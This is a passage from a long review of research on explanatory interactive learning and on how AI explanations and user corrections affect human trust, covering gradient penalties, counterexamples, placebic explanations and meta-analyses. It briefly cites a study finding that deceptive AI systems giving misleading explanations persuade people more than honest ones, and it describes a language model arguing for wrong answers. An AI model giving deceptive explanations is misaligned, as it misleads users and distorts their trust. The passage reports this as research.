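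The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The last term keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term applies the user's correction by penalising the model for being sensitive to features the user has marked as irrelevant. $A$ is 1 for each marked feature and 0 for the rest. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the model's output would change if feature $d$ changed slightly.

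If the hockey classifier turns its score into a probability $p$ of hockey with the standard logistic function, the penalty on the address is $(1 - 2p)^2 w_2^2$. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking $w_2$, as intended, or by moving $p$ towards one half, which makes all the model's predictions less confident. The first term of the loss discourages moving $p$ towards one half, so the balance between the two terms matters. Ross and colleagues advised choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the terms have similar orders of magnitude.

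The penalty needs a model with usable derivatives, which rules out decision trees, for example, whereas counterexamples only need a model that can be retrained. But the penalty doesn't enlarge the training set or need random sampling to produce an explanation. Its control is also narrower, because a gradient near zero means that small changes to a feature make little difference, while a counterexample can replace the feature altogether.

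### Tests with perfect corrections

Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on a doctored version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a 4-by-4 patch of pixels in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random, so a network that relied on the patch would fail.

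| Corrections | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One counterexample per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The network without corrections did best in training and by far the worst on the test. One counterexample per picture recovered most of the lost accuracy, and using more than three added little. The difference between five counterexamples and the gradient penalty is too small to favour either method.

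This is good evidence that the corrections work once a model has them, but no person interacted with the model. The program corrected every training picture, far more than any person would. As is common in active learning, Teso and Kersting simulated the annotator, and they assumed that the corrections were always right and never missed an irrelevant feature.

They also found a case where perfect corrections hardly helped. The task was to classify 5-by-5 grids of coloured pixels. In every positive grid, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. Negative grids met neither condition, so the model could learn which of the two rules the user had in mind only from corrections to its explanations.

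Counterexamples had little effect on an L2 SVM, the kind used in the worked example. The model had 300 features, one for every pair of pixels, and the right rule needed only a few. An L2 SVM minimises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones, so it could keep using both rules. An L1 SVM minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. It leaned towards the top-row rule by default, but moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured it. Teso and Kersting concluded that corrections can steer a classifier towards the right concept as long as the classifier can represent that concept clearly. When corrections fail because the model is unsuitable, the user can't easily tell that this is the reason.

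The last simulation used the atheism and Christianity posts again, and corrections steadily improved the explanations. But the researchers had already removed the headers, including the word "Posting", so the experiment didn't test whether corrections could overcome the best-known fault in that dataset. An automatic procedure, rather than readers, produced the list of relevant words, which was about a fifth of the total.

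Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, including Teso and Kersting, applied the approach to a real scientific problem in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). They photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungal disease, using a camera that records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A neural network distinguished healthy discs from diseased ones with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, which was suspiciously high because many infected leaves had no visible spots. The explanations showed that the network recognised diseased samples mainly by the nutrient gel underneath the leaf.

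A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers used this decision to make a mask for every image. They then retrained the network with a gradient penalty, applied to one of its later layers instead of the raw pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the test images still contained the gel, which was a clue to the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the background with an average colour, the corrected network did better than the original, by 87% to 81% with one choice of average and by 82% to 50% with another. An ordinary test can make a successful correction look harmful, because models score higher on it if they use the confounder that the correction taught the network to ignore.

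The correction only partly worked on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got the network to ignore the background completely. They suggest that colour images hold too little other information about the disease.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. The researchers trained networks to label people in photographs as male or female and tried to stop the networks relying on the background. They tested CAIPI, gradient penalties and a combination of the two in 22 settings, using existing outlines of the people in place of a user's corrections. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the highlighted region overlapped with the person. The best overlap was 0.502, up from 0.316 without corrections,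 but accuracy in that setting dropped from 74.6% to 66.1%.

Only two settings improved on the original accuracy, and the larger gain was about two more correct classifications among the 257 test photographs. The other setting, which combined both methods, had an accuracy of 74.9% and raised the overlap to 0.463, probably the best compromise. The test and training photographs came from the same collection, so some of the accuracy lost in the other settings may have come from the model no longer relying on a background that was useful only within that collection.

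Altered copies might help a model simply by adding variety to its training data, whatever the user marks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a sensible control for this. A program generates altered images, and a teacher accepts or discards each one. The teacher can be a person, a network trained on data without the confounder, or a procedure that chooses at random. If the random teacher helped as much as the others, the feedback would be contributing nothing.

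### Trust in a learner that explains itself

Teso and Kersting also wanted to know whether a learner's explanations affect trust. Seventeen students watched a system learn to classify 3-by-3 black-and-white images. The students knew that an image was positive if its two top corners were white. Each of the three sessions had five rounds and used the same images, predictions and labels. The system was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

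The first session had no explanations. In the others, the system highlighted the two pixels that most influenced its prediction. In the second session, the highlighted pixels were the correct corners from the fourth round on, but in the third session the system never highlighted them consistently. The students answered three questions after each session.

| Students answering "yes" (of 17) | No explanations | Explanations became right | Explanations stayed wrong |
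|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 11 (65%) | 13 (76%) | 5 (29%) |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 (35%) | 11 (65%) | 2 (12%) |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 7 (41%) |

Teso and Kersting concluded that explanations appropriately drive trust, but the evidence is stronger for bad explanations than for good ones. They report no significance tests, though the totals limit what a test could show. Five more students believed in the right rule in the second session than in the first. Even if only those five changed their minds, a shift that lopsided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The fall from 11 students to 2 would happen by chance at most about 2% of the time, whichever students changed their minds.

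The paper doesn't report varying the order of the sessions. If every student took them in the order listed, they saw the wrong explanations straight after the right ones, which could have sharpened the contrast. They had also seen all the images once by the second session.

More importantly, the students only watched someone else label the images, and even that annotator never corrected an explanation. The questionnaire therefore tested whether explanations change what observers believe about a learner, but it didn't test directability, the part of Teso and Kersting's argument that depends on users being able to correct the system themselves.

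Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study and randomly assigned each of 106 people to one of the three conditions, which removed order effects. Participants saw 30 images while the system's accuracy rose in stages from 50% to 100%, and then filled in a full trust questionnaire. Those who saw wrong explanations trusted the system significantly less than either of the other groups, even though its last ten predictions were all correct. Correct explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with no explanations. This agrees with the better-supported part of the earlier result, but the participants again only watched the system.

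### Corrections from real people

In the worked example, a single wrong mark made the classifier depend entirely on the address. Simulated annotators never make such mistakes, so the method's practical value depends on how often human annotators make them.

The largest study of the question is fairly reassuring. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori, Teso and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in all. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The experiments mainly tested whether the order of the model's mistakes mattered, because an earlier study had found that people who saw an AI do well at first later relied on it too much.

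In the first experiment, the model's boxes were right 60% of the time overall for every participant. Halfway through, accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed constant for the rest. The order of better and worse performance had a small effect on how much people agreed with the model, and only within a single session. It had small and inconsistent effects on the quality of their corrections, which was generally satisfactory, and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought the model was.

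However, almost anyone can recognise a face, even a blurred one, whereas it takes expertise to know that nutrient gel is a bad reason to diagnose a leaf. The classifier was also fictional, so no model learned from these corrections.

People agree less when the right explanation is a matter of judgement. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) recruited 175 people who knew football to judge a real model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal. For each shot, participants saw the players' positions and a chart of how much each feature, such as distance to the goal, raised or lowered the estimate. They rated the explanation and could flag features they thought the model had misused.

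Participants flagged an average of 1.8 features in explanations with low ratings and 0.7 in those with high ratings. This suggests that the flags were not arbitrary, but some agreement is likely because the same people gave both the ratings and the flags. The researchers also dropped participants who never flagged anything and explanations on which the raters disagreed. This is reasonable for building a clean dataset, but a system that learns from one user has no other raters to compare with. The study also had no independent record of which features the model had misused.

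The effort a correction takes may also affect how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. They were checking answers rather than explanations, but they still had to notice a fault and report it. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they made fewer corrections and let more errors through than the other half. CAIPI may have an advantage here, since its users only have to mark what is irrelevant.

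The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Confounders are probably more like the second type, because a highlighted e-mail address looks reasonable to someone who hasn't thought about why it shouldn't count. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than those who liked it, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

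Unlike these three studies, *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) fed people's corrections back into the model they were judging. Twenty people taught a system group physical activities by acting them out and describing them aloud. The system explained what it had learned in the same form, and the users corrected it. The learned programs became 16.7% more complete on average, although 16 of the 20 users had time for only one round. Results varied widely (standard deviation 18.5). The figure compares programs before and after the corrections, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of further teaching.

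*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared teaching with and without explanations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug across a table. They knew it should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from people and electronics. Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without further comment. In another, it first showed how it would currently do the task. In the third, it named the goal it was unsure about, such as its distance from the laptop.

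The robot's learned objective moved closer to the intended one only when the robot had named the goal. But in that condition the learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the named goal, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on it. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the objective slightly worse. The explanation seems to have helped largely by changing how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations that followed.

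Explanations also affected the teachers. Most people who heard the goal named said they had emphasised it, while those who watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But explanations didn't make the work feel easier, and only five of the twelve teachers liked them best. Another five preferred to watch the robot's attempt because it gave them something concrete to fix.

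## Whether explanations alone change trust

The people who taught these classifiers and robots could respond to an explanation by correcting it or demonstrating something new, but most people who see an explanation can only read it. If a mail program highlights the word "stanley" as its explanation, the user can trust the program more, trust it less or carry on as before.

### How far belief should move

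Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that the hockey classifier uses the right rule, which means looking at hockey terms and not at the enthusiast's address. The program then highlights three sensible hockey words. How much this should reassure the user depends on how often a classifier with a bad rule would produce an equally good-looking explanation. If $R$ means that the rule is right and $G$ that the explanation looks good, Bayes' theorem gives the user's new degree of belief:

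$$\Pr(R \mid G) = \frac{\Pr(G \mid R)\Pr(R)}{\Pr(G \mid R)\Pr(R) + \Pr(G \mid \text{not } R)\Pr(\text{not } R)}$$

Suppose a good-looking explanation appears 90% of the time when a classifier's rule is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A user who sees one should then raise their belief that the rule is right from 0.5 to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10)$, or 0.82. But some explanation methods make bad models look good. If a good-looking explanation appears 80% of the time when the rule is wrong, belief should rise only to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.40)$, or 0.53. The user sees the same three words in both cases, and one whose belief rises to 0.82 in the second case has miscalibrated trust.

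An explanation can make a model look better than it is without anyone intending it. A display that shows only the three most important words will hide the model's reliance on an address that ranks fourth, and a language model can write a plausible case for almost any answer. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) studied such explanations and reports its main finding in its title.

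| Belief that the rule is right | Before | After a good-looking explanation | After a bad-looking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models look good 20% of the time | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Bad models look good 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

With the more faithful method, the user has a 55% chance of seeing a good-looking explanation and a 45% chance of seeing a bad one. The average belief afterwards is $0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11$, which is 0.50 again. So if half of all classifiers use the right rule, explanations should raise trust in some, lower it in others, and leave the average unchanged. When explanations raise average trust across a fair mixture of good and bad models, people either started out too sceptical or were too easily impressed by the explanations.

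Bad explanations can also change belief more than good ones, especially when the user is already fairly confident. If belief starts at 0.8, a good-looking explanation from the honest method raises it to 0.95, while a bad-looking one lowers it to 0.33. This may be why wrong explanations reduced trust in Schramowski and colleagues' experiment while right ones didn't significantly increase it. Their participants had just watched the system get its last ten answers right, so a good explanation could raise their trust only a little.

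In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, even though they could see how often it was right. Strange explanations gave them good reason to doubt how the classifier would do on new images, but not to misjudge its accuracy on images they had already seen it classify.

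### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation that is equally likely to appear with a good model and a bad one should not change people's beliefs about whether the model is good. Psychologists have long studied whether such explanations do change beliefs. In the 1970s, Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask 120 people at a library copier to let the researcher go first. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed to "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", which gives no reason beyond the request itself. Psychologists call such explanations placebic.

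Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, split evenly into three groups, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

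On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, the placebic and real groups had the same median. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, this is only suggestive, as Eiband and colleagues acknowledge. A split of none against four would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content. Users read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason explains nothing, but the promise of the best result was relevant because the mother had agreed to eat salad if avoiding it would affect the result too much. All four people in the placebo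 group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her.

Later studies don't agree on whether empty ("placebic") explanations raise trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several. In one, placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often than no explanation did. In another, by Bingjie Liu, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

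Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment measured satisfaction and learning, not trust. They asked 189 people to pick the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one group read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run. A second group read an informative explanation, for example that the person would live long and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. A third group got only the right answers.

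People were equally satisfied with the AI whichever kind of explanation it gave. In a later test without help, those who had read informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for the placebic group and 2.9 for the group given no explanations. Only the difference between the informative and placebic groups was statistically significant, but the informative group also earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the others. The same researchers' chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had a similar result. Both studies are evidence that people can't tell a useful explanation from a useless one by how satisfied they are with it. They don't really show a placebo effect, because placebic explanations didn't leave people significantly more satisfied than no explanation in either study.

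Eiband and colleagues recommended that experiments include a group given placebic explanations, which contain no useful information, because comparing explanations only with no explanation can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of having any text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of electricity forecasts and found that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. However, the study's readers were language models standing in for people.

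A plausible explanation doesn't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues showed people an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won or lost. Some people also saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded right but didn't reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

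### Two attempts to pool the evidence

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use later in the paper. "Weak" seems more accurate, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

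The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and correlations in individual settings vary more widely. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Atf and Lewis put the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations follow a bell curve, most lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The effect of explanations on trust might therefore range from almost none to a fair amount, depending on the setting.

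The average is also hard to interpret because Atf and Lewis mixed study designs and measures of trust. A correlation from an experiment that randomly gives explanations to some people and not to others measures an effect. But a correlation can also come from a survey that asks the same people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. People who already like the system may well rate it highly on both, in which case their trust is influencing their rating of the explanations. The average isn't specific to explanations that people can only read either, since 40 of the 90 studies presented explanations in interactive dashboards. It's also unclear how Atf and Lewis selected the studies, because they say they excluded qualitative studies without the necessary statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation.

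Explanations that make a bad model look good would raise trust in it, so a positive correlation between explanations and trust would not show that the extra trust was deserved, even if every study were a perfect experiment.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled a more uniform set of experiments, but they measured the accuracy of people's decisions, not trust. All had a control group and a task with right and wrong answers. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help, with a standardised mean difference (the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores) of 0.52. Compared with people given the advice without explanations, their advantage was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, from 7,706 participants). At that size, a randomly chosen person with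 explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with advice alone about 53 times in 100.

Even that may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which covers problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
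| High | 0.28 | Yes |
| All except high | 0.07 | No |

The 0.28 is uncertain because only four of the 33 studies in the review had a high risk of bias, but the pattern is what we would expect if weak methods inflated the results. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

If all of Atf and Lewis's studies had been experiments with two equal groups, their correlation would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, several times Haag's 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies, and many of Atf and Lewis's may not have been experiments. Still, it suggests that explanations improve how people feel about an AI more than how well they use it. Part of the small gain in accuracy may also come from added trust, since people who follow more of an accurate AI's advice score higher even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

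### Right answers and wrong ones

To test whether people are getting better at spotting an AI's mistakes, an experiment has to score their judgments of right and wrong answers separately. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with language models in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants would have found the problems too hard to check. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

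| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Cases for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't support this very well. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two widened as much as it did with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points, which could easily be chance because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Their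 measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47% without an explanation and between 41% and 44% with any of the four kinds.

The results for participants who found a reasoning trace helpful support this worry better. These participants then accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Other recent experiments also found that reported trust can change without any improvement in people's judgement. In the two predictive policing studies in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), no explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust, although one format raised reported trust in the first study. For AI planners, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that correctness affected trust far more than explanations did. People became less inclined to trust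 planners after using a language model whose plans were right half the time, and explanations restored trust on only one of six questions.

The effect of explanations on trust also depends on when people see the advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Explanations increased reported trust only among people who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Making people commit first increased over-reliance, which it was supposed to reduce. Reported trust and reliance were only weakly correlated.

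Explanations do seem to help people catch errors in at least one setting. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that highlighted its explanation on the maze, and varied the effort and benefits of engaging with the task. The researchers tried to exclude trust as a factor, for instance by never giving the AI human traits. An explanation that makes an answer easy to check can help people rely on an AI more appropriately without changing how much they trust it.

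### A range instead of a single example

A counterfactual explanation of a house price might be that the model would have valued the house at €50,000 less if the living area had been 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres, so the user learns a bit more about how the model behaves.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses. One group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, and the others saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. After 40 houses with feedback on the true price, participants decided for each of 30 more whether to let the AI make the estimate or make it themselves. They saw neither the AI's prediction nor an explanation before choosing, so their choices depended on the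 impression they had already formed. A chance to win a £50 gift card gave them a reason to choose well.

The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the other two groups did not. The effect disappeared for the half of the houses where Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features. Every group, including the one without explanations, chose the AI for most of those houses.

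The likely reason is that people had less information and doubted their own estimates. If so, their reliance changed without a change in trust, which Lee and See's account allows. The interval group's extra reliance is harder to interpret. People made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But the interval group was no better than the others at predicting the AI's output, and because Röber and colleagues used only one model, they couldn't check whether intervals would have made people rely just as much on a bad one.

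### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, it may be better to show them only to people who would otherwise rely on the AI too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. In each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

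Trust predicted the next decision well. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When it was high, they accepted 26% of wrong ones, compared with 8% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. That looks much stronger than the correlation Spillner and colleagues found, but Srinivasan and Thomason correlated averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between individuals.

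One group saw a short argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was at 4 or below. In those cases, under-reliance fell by 13–31% compared with people who never saw explanations, and final decisions became more accurate. Showing explanations in every case worked less well, and made the doctors' decisions worse overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations stopped believing them after seeing too many misleading ones. Showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8, reduced over-reliance in those cases by 10–23%.

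A language model wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, right or wrong. This makes it similar to the flatterer in the worked example, so its arguments should have changed people's beliefs very little. They could still help, because people with low trust were rejecting too much advice from an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. But if the arguments only made people accept more advice, over-reliance should also have risen, and the total of under-reliance and over-reliance fell. Perhaps the arguments for wrong answers were less convincing, or people thought harder because they had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced errors when trust was high.

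The method depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI at that moment. Participants reported their trust after every question, which few people would put up with at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but couldn't do so accurately enough.

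## Whether giving feedback raises or lowers trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants could reject the AI's advice, but nothing they did changed it. In many other systems, users can correct the AI's answers, and there are equally good reasons to expect this to raise or lower trust.

People usually think a decision procedure is fairer when they can voice an opinion, and this seems to increase their trust. In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (1995), Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza describe an experiment with existing management teams. Members trusted their leader more when the leader considered their input and when they had more influence on the decision, partly because the procedure seemed fairer. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a similar result by Van den Bos and colleagues, and add that in both studies having a say lowered trust if the input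 was ignored. If people treat a classifier like a team leader, they should trust it more when they can correct it, as long as it appears to learn.

But correcting a system also draws attention to its mistakes. A user who agrees with an answer moves on, while one who disagrees has to stop and fix it, and the effort may make the mistake easier to remember. Suppose a classifier gets 72 out of 90 answers right, which is 80%. If each mistake weighs 1.5 times as much in the user's memory as a right answer, the classifier will seem to have been right only 72/(72 + 27), or 73%, of the time. For an accuracy of $p$ and a weight of $m$ on each mistake, the user's impression is

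$$\frac{p}{p + m(1-p)}$$

This falls as $m$ rises, whether or not the system learns anything from the corrections.

### Adjusting a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that most people would use a forecasting algorithm if they knew nothing about its record. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they were much more likely to prefer a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

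In the new experiments, people predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. Before seeing any of a statistical model's forecasts, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own predictions. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some people had to use its forecasts unchanged and others could change them within limits.

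| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | | 68% |

Study 1 had 288 participants in a university laboratory and Study 2 had 816 online. The size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. That is odd if people wanted control in order to fix the model's errors, because moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would only cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5. People who could adjust by two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. This looks a lot like the value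 team members place on having a say.

However, choosing the model shows reliance, not necessarily trust. In the first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences in how confident people were in the model.

Study 3 gives better evidence about trust. For the first ten forecasts, 818 people had no choice of method. Half used the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% now chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. At the end, they also had more confidence in the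 model relative to themselves than the other group did.

Giving up control is a fairly convincing sign of trust, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. People who used the unchanged model in the first round made no forecasts of their own, so they never found out how badly they would have done and may have overestimated their own judgement.

People who relied more on the model also made more accurate forecasts in this task. In the second round, those who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who adjusted it without a limit.

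Control appeals to people whether forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

The participants' adjustments changed the forecasts that counted towards their bonus, but the model did not learn from them. Participants also saw only the model's average error after ten forecasts, never its error on a particular student. They had no individual mistakes to remember, so these experiments could not show whether correcting mistakes lowers trust.

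### Correcting boxes around faces

In Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 face-detection experiment, the system made memorable mistakes. Each of the 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs and saw 18 errors, in which the system had either drawn a box around something that wasn't a face or missed a face.

About half of the participants had to correct the system's errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. They read that the system would learn from their corrections, and after each round they waited 45 seconds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and understood that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The researchers had set all the results in advance, so the corrections had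 no effect.

Honeycutt and colleagues expected trust to rise if the corrections seemed to work and to fall if they didn't. Instead, people who corrected boxes trusted the system less, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. They also thought it was less accurate. The difference in trust was moderate and accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

People had noticed the changes in accuracy and rated them in the right direction. Compared with those who saw no change, those who saw the system improve were also more convinced that it was using their corrections properly, but they didn't trust it significantly more. This is some evidence against the idea that having a say builds trust. However, everyone had seen 18 errors by the time they filled in the questionnaire, so someone who judged the system by its whole record had no reason to trust an improving one more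 than a declining one. The order of a model's mistakes made no difference to trust in Pesenti and colleagues' experiments either.

The trust score was the average of people's agreement with three statements: that the system performed reliably, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. The first two are close to judgements of accuracy, so the lower trust and the lower perceived accuracy may be largely the same result measured twice. The tests also only compare the two groups with each other, so they don't show whose trust was better suited to a system that was right 80% of the time.

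Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the errors made people remember them more strongly. They proposed this after seeing the results and didn't test what anyone remembered. As a rough check, we can use the formula above with a weight of 1.5 on each mistake. A system that is right 90% of the time should then seem about 4 points worse than it is, and one that is right 70% of the time about 9 points worse. The gap between the two groups should therefore have been wider in rounds with more errors. They found no significant sign of this, but a study of this size could easily miss a difference of five points.

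The people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed the system was learning and the only ones who had to wait for it. Their lower trust could have come from the work of correcting, from disappointment with a system that was supposed to improve, or from irritation at the delays. Disappointment is the least likely of these, because people trusted the system less even when it did improve. But the experiment varied correction, belief and waiting together, so it can't show which of them lowered trust.

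### Correction without the promise of learning

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published three more experiments. The first separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it learns. It used the same face-detection task with 107 people and kept the accuracy at 80% throughout. Half of the groups corrected boxes, and the other half only judged whether each result was right. Within each half, one group read that the system would update itself between rounds, and the other read that the researchers would use the responses later for quality control.

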